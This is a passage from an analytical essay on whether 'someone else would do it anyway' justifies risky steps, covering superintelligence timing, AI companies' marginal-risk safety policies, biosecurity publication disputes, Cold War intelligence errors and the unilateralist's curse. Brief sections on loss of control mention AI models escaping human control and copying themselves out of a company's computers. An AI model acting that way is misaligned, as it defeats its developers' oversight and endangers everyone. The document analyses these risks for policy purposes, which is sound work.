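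Häggström accused Bostrom of making criticism easy to evade, because he could defend rapid development and then say that he had only been exploring one perspective. When a commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar charge, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting perspective all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible view. The paper does state this limitation in its abstract, near the beginning, and in its conclusion.

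Another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on the slightest hope of immortality. This is a good reason to doubt that only existing people count. Most people who have ever lived would have gained if such a gamble had succeeded, and everyone alive today could have lost from it.

The commenters also disagreed about how much people care about the distant future. One cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another answered that practically any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all went on to lead happy lives. Both may be right, since people can care about humanity's survival without giving it much weight in everyday decisions.

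Bostrom left the analysis that includes future generations for later work, but said he had shown in 2003 that very long delays could be best from that perspective if they reduced existential risk. His timing formula can give a rough estimate of how long to wait. If the only aim is human survival, deaths from old age no longer count against waiting, and the background risk to humanity replaces each person's own chance of dying. The table assumes that safety research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year and that the background risk is 0.1 percent a year.

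| Launch risk today | Best delay for existing people, in Bostrom's model | Best delay if only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 7 months |
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |

Someone who counts only existing people would launch when the risk fell below 18.6 percent, while someone who counts only humanity's survival would wait until it was below 1 percent. This difference also makes replacement more likely, because an actor who waits for the lower figure can expect a rival who accepts the higher one to launch first, even if both agree on how dangerous the launch is.

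The long delays depend on a low background risk. If that risk were 1 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, someone concerned only with humanity's survival would delay a launch with a 10 percent risk by about 16 months, not 22 years. So even people who give great weight to future generations may disagree about delay if they disagree about how dangerous the world already is.

Medical progress could narrow the gap between the two columns. Bostrom points out that existing people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence if doctors found another way to slow ageing. If they expected age-related decline to slow by 90 percent within five years, he suggests, waiting 50 years might be no worse for them than waiting less than ten is now. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that he treated this as a side case and never estimated how likely it was. That seems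 a serious omission, because his argument is based on the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, and those deaths are a reason for haste only if nothing else is likely to prevent them soon.

### Does waiting store up danger?

Some opponents of delay think waiting could instead make the step more dangerous. Suppose governments stop developers from training new AI systems, but engineers keep improving chips and algorithms. When the pause ends, developers could use all these improvements at once, and AI might advance much faster than it would have without the pause. People call this unused capacity an overhang. Bostrom adds that people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, the pause might last until ordinary consumer hardware could run a dangerous system, and nobody could control who built one.

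The mechanism is plausible, but Bostrom doesn't include it in his models or test it against evidence. In the earlier example, the risk of the step falls to 7.3 percent after three years. To cancel the benefit of waiting, the overhang would have to raise that risk by a third, to about 9.7 percent. That could happen if the pause ended suddenly and developers rushed to use their new chips. It is less likely if the pause also slows chip production, or if governments let developers increase their computing power only gradually afterwards.

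The overhang argument is also hard to combine with the replacement argument. If one developer refuses to build a system and its rivals build it straight away, they use the available computing power and little of it accumulates. A large overhang of unused computing power develops only if nearly everyone holds back, which means that rivals have not replaced the developer who refused. Someone who says that refusing is pointless because others will go ahead can't also say that it will create a large overhang.

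The two arguments are compatible if the refusal delays the rival by a few years. By then chips are cheaper, so the rival can build a more powerful system than the first actor could have built, and other rivals may be able to afford one too. The last column of the earlier table would then be too optimistic, because it assumes that one careless rival takes the same step the first actor refused. Waiting may still be worthwhile, but safety research done in the meantime has to keep up with a more powerful technology and reach more people.

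### Can faster growth shorten a dangerous period?

A broader argument against delay is that humanity is already in danger and needs to get through the dangerous period quickly. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) assume that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe depends on what technology people have. Some levels of technology are riskier than others, perhaps because people learn to make a deadly virus before a vaccine for it.

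If the yearly risk at each level is fixed, the total depends on how long people spend there. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a risk of 0.2 percent a year, after which it is safe. If this takes 50 years, the chance of survival is

*e*^(−0.002 × 50) = 90.5 percent

If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance of survival rises to 95.1 percent. If progress stops partway through the stage, the risk continues indefinitely, so the chance of surviving for a thousand years is only 13.5 percent and catastrophe is eventually certain.

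Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that wealth can make people safer, because richer people value extra consumption less and are willing to give up more of it for safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth can make the next few years more dangerous but bring the safer period sooner. In the latest version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

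All of this assumes that there is a safer period to reach. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this and finds the argument from the Kuznets curve unconvincing, according to a *Summary* of his paper. If the yearly risk never falls far enough, humanity will not survive indefinitely, however fast the economy grows. In his original 2020 version of the argument, Aschenbrenner wrote that catastrophe might be unavoidable if economic growth greatly increases the danger and safety research becomes less productive too quickly.

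The argument is also less conclusive for step risks than for state risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise that developing a technology can itself be dangerous, as when a laboratory experiments with a virus. If developers will run the same experiments anyway, and each is as dangerous now as it would be later, running them sooner doesn't directly change the total risk. If experiments are more dangerous when developers run several at once, haste can increase the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the overall effect of faster progress on these risks ambiguous. Since people mostly use the replacement argument to defend a particular dangerous step, the paper gives them little support for taking it early.

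Their more optimistic results assume that someone regulates technology well. In another example they give, safety measures improve as time passes, however fast technology advances, and speeding up technology turns a limited total risk into an unlimited one. That example may better describe a race between rivals, where no one is in charge overall and legislators and inspectors need time to understand a new technology.

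Refusing one dangerous project also differs from slowing economic growth, because work on vaccines, detectors and safety can continue. Bostrom's 2014 book calls for slowing down technologies that increase existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it, a strategy he named differential technological development. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends this strategy to gain time for making superintelligence safe. A rival may still build what the first actor holds back, but it has no obvious reason to undo the first actor's work on vaccines.

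## Whether a second risk-taker replaces the first or adds to the danger

The calculations about delay assumed that either the first actor or its rival takes the step, but not both. That assumption fits two chemists applying for one job, since the laboratory will hire only one. But two states or companies can both go ahead, and the total danger then depends on how their risks combine.

### How risks combine

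Sometimes the danger depends on a single unknown fact, such as whether a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Suppose physicists had put the chance at 1 percent before the first test. The total risk would have been 1 percent whether one country tested such bombs or ten did, because if the first explosion didn't ignite the atmosphere, later ones of the same kind wouldn't either.

In other cases, each actor runs a separate chance. A laboratory that stores a lethal virus may have an accident however safely other laboratories have stored it. If each of *n* laboratories independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is

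1 − 0.99^*n*

This comes to 1.99 percent for two laboratories, 9.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred.

Finally, the first act may give everyone the means to cause harm, as when a scientist publishes instructions for a weapon. Someone who publishes the same instructions again adds very little to the danger. But the danger lasts as long as people can use the instructions, even if nothing happens at first. It also depends on what readers do, and hardly at all on how careful the author is.

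The replacement argument needs the first actor's risk to take the place of the rival's. With a single unknown fact, it does so even if the rival later runs the same test. With separate chances, it does so only if going ahead stops the rival. Let *r* and *s* again be the two actors' risks and *q* the chance that the rival acts if the first actor refuses. Let *k* be the chance that the rival acts even though the first actor has gone ahead, which the earlier formula took to be zero. The total risk is then about *r* + *k* × *s* if the first actor goes ahead and *q* × *s* if it refuses. Going ahead lowers the total only if, roughly,

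*r* < (*q* − *k*) × *s*

The first actor needs to know how much going ahead would reduce the rival's chance of acting. Suppose the first actor's risk of causing a catastrophe is 4 percent and the rival's is 5 percent. Let *q* be the chance that the rival acts if the first actor holds back, and *k* the chance that the rival acts if the first actor goes ahead. If *q* is 95 percent, going ahead lowers the total risk only if *k* is below about 15 percent. If *k* is also 95 percent, going ahead raises the total risk from 4.75 percent to about 8.6 percent, or roughly 300 million more expected deaths.

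Evidence for a high *q* is often evidence for a high *k* too, which is a problem for the argument. Sakharov believed Stalin would have pursued the hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans did, and both countries ended up with it. A rival that nothing can deter will probably add its risk to the first actor's. The exception is a technology that lets whoever gets it first stop everyone else, as some people expect of superintelligence.

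Risks from AI are probably partly shared and partly independent. If two companies train their models in the same way and the method has a hidden flaw, both models may have it, so the second adds less than its own 1 percent to the total risk. But a company that trains a more capable model every year also takes a new risk every year, and the safe release of one model is little evidence that the next will be safe.

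### Publishing what others could discover

Biologists have twice argued in public about releasing dangerous knowledge that others might have found anyway. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

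Kawaoka replied in *Nature* that leaving out the details would not remove the danger, because enough information was already public to make such a virus. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference before the dispute began. Supporters of publication added that wild viruses might evolve the same ability, so health officials needed to know what to look for. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, unanimously about Kawaoka's and by twelve votes to six about Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

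It is a little odd to claim that an attacker would learn nothing new from the details but health officials would learn something important. Both could be true if the two groups need different details, but anyone who claims both has to explain which details each group needs. "Already public" can also mean that an expert could work out the rest in a few years, which is very different from being able to look it up.

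Two teams had reached similar results at about the same time, which suggests that others would have followed. But a third paper was unlikely within months, because few laboratories could do the work and leading flu researchers had agreed in January 2012 to a pause that lasted a year.

The second dispute concerned horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to harm people. News emerged in 2017 that the virologist David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta had recreated the virus from synthetic DNA. Critics feared that publishing the work would help someone recreate smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. Evans had done the experiment partly to end the debate about whether such a synthesis was possible. He thought the world had to accept that it was and decide what to do about it.

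If the debate was still open, the horsepox experiment gave people new information, much as the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952 had done for Soviet physicists. Two journals reportedly rejected the horsepox paper, but *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. An editor who rejects a paper can be more confident than most people that someone else will take the risk instead, because authors routinely try another journal.

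Even if someone else is certain to publish, the first author brings the danger forward. Suppose that once a method is public, there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that someone will use it to kill everyone, and that another team would have published it five years later. Publishing now adds about 0.5 percentage points of risk, or 40 million expected deaths. Publishing could still be right if it gives other scientists five more years to develop a vaccine, but the author would have to argue for that separately. An author who republishes a method that anyone can already find has a much better excuse.

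### What the AI companies' policies allow

Several AI companies have written a version of the replacement argument into their safety policies. They judge a model partly by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a stated baseline. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares using a fixed baseline, such as the world in 2023, with using whatever is available now, including rivals' models.

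*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), reports that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks compared their risks with competitors' in some way. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The first four have since changed or restated their policies.

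| Company | Policy in 2025 | Policy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones | It separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations alone |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones | In May it described the same framework as the foundation of its approach |
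| Google DeepMind | In February it said that adopting its protocols might depend on whether others did; it removed this sentence in September | It considers rivals' safeguards when judging misuse, and rivals' security when judging whether its own is adequate |
| Meta | A model was critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model | It mostly requires safeguards if a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe |

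Anthropic and OpenAI gave different reasons for their clauses. OpenAI said a rival's unprotected system could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduced the risk. Anthropic said the extra risk attributable to it "would be small". This reasoning may be an example of Glover's illusion of size, because one more percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths however large the danger already is. But Anthropic also promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

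That clause was in the second version of Anthropic's policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still bases the company's promises on competitors' behaviour, but it sets some minimum standards that apply whatever competitors do. For example, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections meant to stop its models from helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For novel weapons, it measures a model's contribution against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's later release can't make the contribution look smaller.

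Meta's old rule was a but-for test, since it set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If two companies each released a model that could guide a terrorist through making the same weapon, neither model would have been unique, just as the but-for test implies that neither Adam nor Barney killed Victor. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the rule in practice.

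Meta largely abandoned the phrase "uniquely enable" in April 2026. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model that could substantially contribute to a catastrophe needs safeguards before release even if other models could contribute as much. To decide which catastrophes to plan for, Meta considers what people could do with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. Its earlier comparison, as the Frontier Model Forum described it, included other companies' frontier models. "Uniquely enable" remains in one part of the definition of a critical risk, where it applies to dangers that Meta cannot reduce in the planned release.

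Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) considers the capabilities and safeguards of similar public models when judging whether people might misuse a model. If those models are as capable and have few safeguards, Google DeepMind thinks that releasing its own probably adds little risk. The framework does not include this comparison in its lists of factors for judging misalignment (when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) and the dangers of automated AI research.

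Google DeepMind also compares itself with other developers when it assesses its security. It may accept its level of protection against theft if this is at least as strong as what they apply to similar models, including models that speed up AI research. But it notes that security also helps stop a model from copying itself out of the company's computers. A rival's poor security doesn't make this less likely to happen at Google, so by relying on the comparison, Google could accept a risk that adds to the rival's.

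### When a rival's weak safeguards make one's own pointless

Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible thing to measure. Their objection is to using a competitor as the baseline. To justify lowering its safeguards, a company has to establish three things:

1. The competitor's model has passed the danger threshold.
2. The competitor hasn't applied equivalent safeguards.
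3. Lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

A competitor's capabilities are difficult to assess because companies struggle to measure even their own models. Anthropic, for example, introduced its ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether it needed them. A competitor's published results may also come from different tests or exaggerate what its model can do. Its safeguards are difficult to assess because companies keep some of them secret, and two quite different methods may work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of judging how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

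These errors do not cancel out, because a company that underestimates a rival's model will leave its own safeguards in place, while one that overestimates the model or overlooks some of its protections may remove safeguards that were still useful. Companies under pressure to compete also have a motive to think well of their own precautions and badly of their rivals'.

Williams and colleagues argue that the danger of misuse stays the same only if at least three conditions hold: people who want to cause harm must know about the competitor's unsafe model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. Even a company that is right about the first two conditions may be wrong about the third.

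Suppose that 100 people want an AI's help in making a biological weapon, and that 60 of them can already use a little-known company's unsafe model. If a famous company drops its safeguards because that model exists, the other 40 can get help too. Some of them may never have heard of the obscure model, while others may have lacked the computers or skill to run it. The original 60 may also benefit, since one model might be good at a part of the work that the other does badly. The second model would add no danger only if everyone who wanted help already knew about the first, could run it, and would gain nothing from having both. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and think the third is unlikely to hold.

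These objections are weaker when the competitor's model is as capable as the company's own, widely known and free to download. Anyone determined enough to plan an attack would probably find it, and its developer couldn't take it back. A second release would add little, as with a weapon design that has already been published. A company in that position could reasonably spend its money on something more useful than guarding against that one kind of misuse. But if the competitor's model runs only on the competitor's computers, the competitor can still improve its safeguards or withdraw it.

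### Accidents and loss of control

A terrorist needs only one model that will help, so a second may add little danger. But accidents can increase with each additional unsafe model. Williams and colleagues mention models that give harmful medical advice, assist suicide attempts or worsen users' mental health. If two companies have 100 million users each, and one lowers its standards to match the other's, the number of people using a weakly protected model doubles. Most of that company's users would have been safer if it had kept its standards, even though the other model was already available.

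Those harms are serious but not existential. Loss of control could be existential, and Williams and colleagues think the total risk is even less likely to stay the same in that case. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, a second with the same chance could double the risk. Escaped models might also share code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour, in which case treating the two chances as independent would underestimate the danger.

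So a company can't defend weak controls on a model that might escape by saying that a rival's controls are just as weak. It might argue that strong controls would slow it down and let the rival lead. This is the argument for putting careful actors ahead of careless ones, and it requires the company to show that its lead reduces the risk from the rival by more than its own weaker controls add. OpenAI's clause covers every kind of severe harm that its framework tracks. But the clause also requires that the overall risk not meaningfully increase, and if OpenAI applies that condition honestly, it should in principle prevent the company from using the clause for most accidents and escapes.

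### Conditions that might prevent a slide

The companies have a reasonable case for some flexibility. Safeguards take time and money, and a developer that keeps expensive ones may lose business to a competitor without making anyone much safer. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a baseline fixed in 2023 would ignore later changes in the world, including changes unrelated to AI. It also doubts that developers could keep to fixed standards for long without industry-wide rules. Google DeepMind says that some protections have much less value to society unless all the relevant developers adopt them. Protection against theft is one example, because a thief who wants a certain ability can steal the least protected model that has it.

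OpenAI attached the most explicit conditions. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed. It would announce any adjustment, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under the framework itself, OpenAI would also share information to support the claim that its safeguards were stronger. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

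The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer should prevent one kind of race. If every company had this rule and could measure safeguards perfectly, the least careful company would have no excuse to weaken its safeguards further, though the others could still weaken theirs almost to its level. But if each company slightly overrates its own safeguards, two companies can both believe they are the more careful one, and each can use the other as a reason to relax.

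Other industries rarely let a competitor's bad record lower the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers. European transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones, but require the new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. Under this rule, an AI company that compared itself with its competitors would have to be at least as safe as the safest of them.

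Williams and colleagues think standards could fall in two ways. One company might abandon its safeguards and cause the others to follow quickly, so that the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. Or many small reductions might accumulate without anyone noticing, a problem the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose five companies each start with a 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, and each then lets its risk grow by a tenth on ten occasions. No single increase adds more than about a quarter of a percentage point, but by the end each company's risk is 2.6 percent. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe rises from 4.9 percent to 12.3 percent.

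A limit on total risk would expose this kind of slide, but companies have been reluctant to set one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them. The scores reflect written policies rather than conduct, but without a stated limit, a company can always describe its next step as a small increase in risk.

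A court might judge this reasoning more harshly than the companies do. Williams and colleagues imagine a man who has worked without protection in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can correctly say that the man would have fallen ill even if that owner had taken precautions, because the other four took none. Some legal systems would drop the but-for test and hold every owner liable. An AI company that removed a safeguard because of a competitor could be in an even worse position, because installing the safeguard showed that it knew about the danger. The threat of liability may discourage companies from causing accidents that leave someone to sue them, but it can do little to deter them from causing an extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

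## Whether decision-makers can judge what others will do

GovAI's researchers doubted that an AI company can reliably judge even the models and safeguards a competitor already has. The replacement probability *q* is harder to judge, because it depends on what a rival would do if the first actor refused. Rivals hide their progress and sometimes exaggerate it, and the people who estimate *q* often benefit from a high estimate. An actor that refuses may eventually see whether somebody else takes the risk, but one that goes ahead never finds out what would have happened if it had refused, so nobody can prove its estimate wrong.

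### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. Politicians warned of a "missile gap". The table compares the more cautious projections that the agencies agreed in February 1960 with what the Soviets built. It comes from *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history edited by Bird and Bird.

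| | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force projection | Most agencies' projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 intercontinental missile launchers, and the missile gap turned out to have been in America's favour.

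Soviet secrecy explains part of the error. Before the satellites, analysts who found no launch sites could not tell whether none existed or they had looked in the wrong places. The Air Force assumed the latter. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a programme as large as the one the agencies feared would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, when his son asked him why, he answered that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. A rival that wants to look unstoppable can lead others to set *q* too high.

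Greg Thielmann, who wrote the Arms Control Association's article, also blames a confusion between what the Soviets could build and what they probably would. Americans compared the Soviet Union's possible missiles with their own planned ones. The CIA's 1968 talking paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, similarly criticizes the public debate, though it denies that the estimates caused the crisis. In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the estimates now described what the Soviets would probably do. A week later, senators demanded to know why the CIA had changed its standard. People who use the replacement argument make the same mistake if they show that a rival can take a step and conclude that it will.

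The estimates also matched the interests of the people who made them. In 1960 the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1961, the Army and Navy expected about 50, and the CIA's figure fell in between. A large Soviet force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would control, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach conclusions that suit oneself, would produce this pattern. But the Soviets had only about four, so even the Army and Navy, which had a reason to guess low, were more than ten times too high.

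The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the shared error to an assumption that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack. The agencies had earlier predicted 500 long-range Soviet bombers. CIA economists undermined that forecast when they studied the bombers' tail numbers and inferred that the factory built the planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force supposed. After Sputnik, the agencies gave up the bomber forecast. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts then changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

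### The bomb that came early

A decade earlier, American analysts had made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. In July 1948 the CIA said that the Soviets might have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 but would most probably have one in mid-1953. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, as Steury (2005) recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. General Groves had predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years, and President Truman thought they would never build a bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

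The CIA's analysts estimated the Soviet timetable from that of the American project. They also believed that the Soviets were short of good uranium ore, because they trusted pre-war geological surveys over evidence from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany. The works was producing 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, could only be for making uranium metal, and there was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. In 1946 the analysts had said only that the bomb would come between 1950 and 1953, and their later estimates were more precise but less accurate.

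The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later said "I don't think we were taken by surprise", arguing that the error was only a few months. He was measuring from the earliest date his analysts had thought possible, rather than the date they had called most likely. According to the National Security Archive, not everyone in Congress accepted his claim.

Research on nuclear programmes disagrees about whether estimates of rivals are usually too high or too low, which makes it hard for an actor to correct for the error. A researcher writing for Good Authority found that since the 1960s intelligence agencies have underestimated countries' progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it. But Koch, in *Weapons grade*, describes work by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo that found a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference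 paper, calls the American record uneven, with errors in both directions. These researchers may have counted different things, since an agency can overestimate how many countries want a bomb and still underestimate how close one of them is to building it.

### How sure should officials be?

There is better evidence that officials are too sure of themselves. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed about 63,000 judgements about world affairs by nearly 1,900 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. The gap was larger for the statements they thought likely, which means they were especially prone to believe things that were false. Ninety-six percent of the officials would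 have scored better if they had been less certain about everything.

An error that large could reverse a decision about existential risk. Suppose again that the first actor's risk is 4 percent and the rival's is 5 percent, so going ahead lowers the danger if *q* is above 80 percent. An adviser who puts *q* at 90 percent would recommend going ahead, expecting to cut the risk by half a percentage point. If *q* is really 57 percent, going ahead adds 1.15 percentage points of risk, or 92 million expected deaths.

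These were quick answers to a survey, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. Another, of 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons, found that the judgements were overconfident at first but improved. Two minutes of training also made the surveyed officials noticeably less overconfident, so overconfidence seems at least partly correctable.

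But most forecasts about rivals concern what they have or will do, while *q* concerns how they would respond to a refusal. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, American analysts hardly ever considered that Soviet military programmes might be partly a reaction to something else. They treated Soviet intentions as fixed and tried to discover them. Satellites could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not how many it would have built if the United States had built fewer.

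### The unilateralist's curse

Even if an actor knew its rivals well, it could be wrong about whether the step was worth taking. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several actors who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take a step that affects them all, and each actor's estimate of the step's value is as likely to be too high as too low. If they all act on their own estimates, the step is taken whenever the most optimistic actor favours it, so such steps happen too often. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated what the prize is worth.

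If each of *n* actors has an independent chance *p* of wrongly thinking a harmful step worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *p* is 5 percent, this comes to 40 percent for ten actors and 64 percent for twenty, even if none of them is selfish or reckless. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released some after reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm", and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

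Having many independent actors makes replacement likely, as the replacement argument claims, but it also makes it likely that whoever acts has misjudged. Suppose that one of twenty actors wrongly thinks a harmful step worthwhile. The chance that at least one of the other nineteen makes the same mistake, *q*, is 62 percent, so the actor can truthfully say that someone else will probably take the step. Refusing would still prevent it in the remaining 38 percent of cases, when all nineteen others judge the step not worth taking.

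If every actor is equally dangerous and only one will act, an actor's decision matters only when all the others would hold back. For an actor who doesn't know whether the step is harmful, their holding back is evidence that it is. Suppose that each actor judges correctly 95 percent of the time, and that good and bad steps are equally common. If one actor is in favour and another against, the chances are even. If one is in favour and two are against, the step is bad nineteen times out of twenty. An actor who is alone in favour, with nineteen against, should be almost certain that its own judgment is wrong. A high *q* therefore makes the decision less important but doesn't justify going ahead, because going ahead is probably wrong in the cases where the decision still matters.

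The calculation assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. If all twenty rely on the same theory, the chance that somebody acts may be close to 5 percent rather than 64 percent. But if that theory is wrong, they will all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Competitors who have read the same research and hired each other's staff probably fall between fully independent and fully shared errors.

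### Remedies, and when they work

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse, and suggest three ways to do so.

Actors can share their information and reasoning before anyone decides, if they know who the others are and can talk to them. They may still disagree afterwards. Sharing can also defeat its purpose if the information is dangerous, such as instructions for a weapon.

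If decision-makers can't communicate, each can ask what the step would be worth if its own estimate were the highest. In the paper's simplest example, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least half the typical error, and with four, only if it is at least about as large as the typical error. But to find the right threshold, an actor has to know roughly how many others there are and how wrong they tend to be, and few people can do such calculations reliably.

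Finally, actors can let the group decide without changing their own opinions, by obeying existing laws, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest actor decides would remove the unilateralist's curse, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else, though Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt it. Deferring to the group works fully only if everyone complies. National laws don't settle disputes between countries, because the country most optimistic about the step can permit it.

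It also matters who votes, because a vote among only those who can act will favour the optimists. Actors who thought the step a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it. This seems a serious problem for advanced AI, since people who thought it too dangerous to build are unlikely to run a company that can build it.

Deferring to the group makes most sense when the others have considered a step and held back, because their restraint is evidence against it and one more refusal may prevent it. Deferring is less useful against an actor who will ignore the group. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, each able to alter the world's climate. Four agree to obey a majority vote on whether to do so, while the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. If the majority votes no, the four can't stop the fifth by refusing to act themselves. But the fifth nation's intention isn't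 evidence that altering the climate is a good idea, and it gives the others no reason to go first unless they would do it more safely.

Partial compliance still helps if no actor has decided yet. If ten of the twenty actors each took enough care to cut their chance of a mistake from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance that somebody takes the harmful step would fall from 64 percent to about 46 percent.

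Bostrom and colleagues admit that history might not have gone better if people had always followed their advice. Many reformers, inventors and whistleblowers acted against the judgement of nearly everyone around them. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may have been too strong in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, bases its criticism on their admission. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, adds that institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug should usually pass it on, because later tests exist to catch the harm. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI involves all three. The historical objection is weak there, since gains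 from a thousand successful mavericks would not make up for one who caused an extinction.

### Tests for honest use

Someone who sincerely believes that a rival will act should be willing to write down how likely this is, and by when, before deciding. Otherwise it is easy to keep the conclusion and change the reason, as the Air Force's analysts did when 500 bombers became 500 missiles. Once the actor has gone ahead, people cannot check *q* itself, but they can check related predictions, such as when the rival will test its next system. An adviser who keeps getting those wrong deserves less trust about *q*. Since officials tend to believe whatever statement they are asked to judge, it would also help to ask some advisers how likely the rival is to act and others how likely it is to hold back. If the two answers add up to much more than 100 percent, at least one is too high.

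The actor should also name the replacement, because "someone will do it" is hard to disprove. If the replacement is a particular laboratory or government, one can ask whether it has the money, staff and desire to act, and whether it would carry on if the first actor stopped. Inlow's question about construction workers was a good one because it checked whether anyone had seen what a large missile programme would need.

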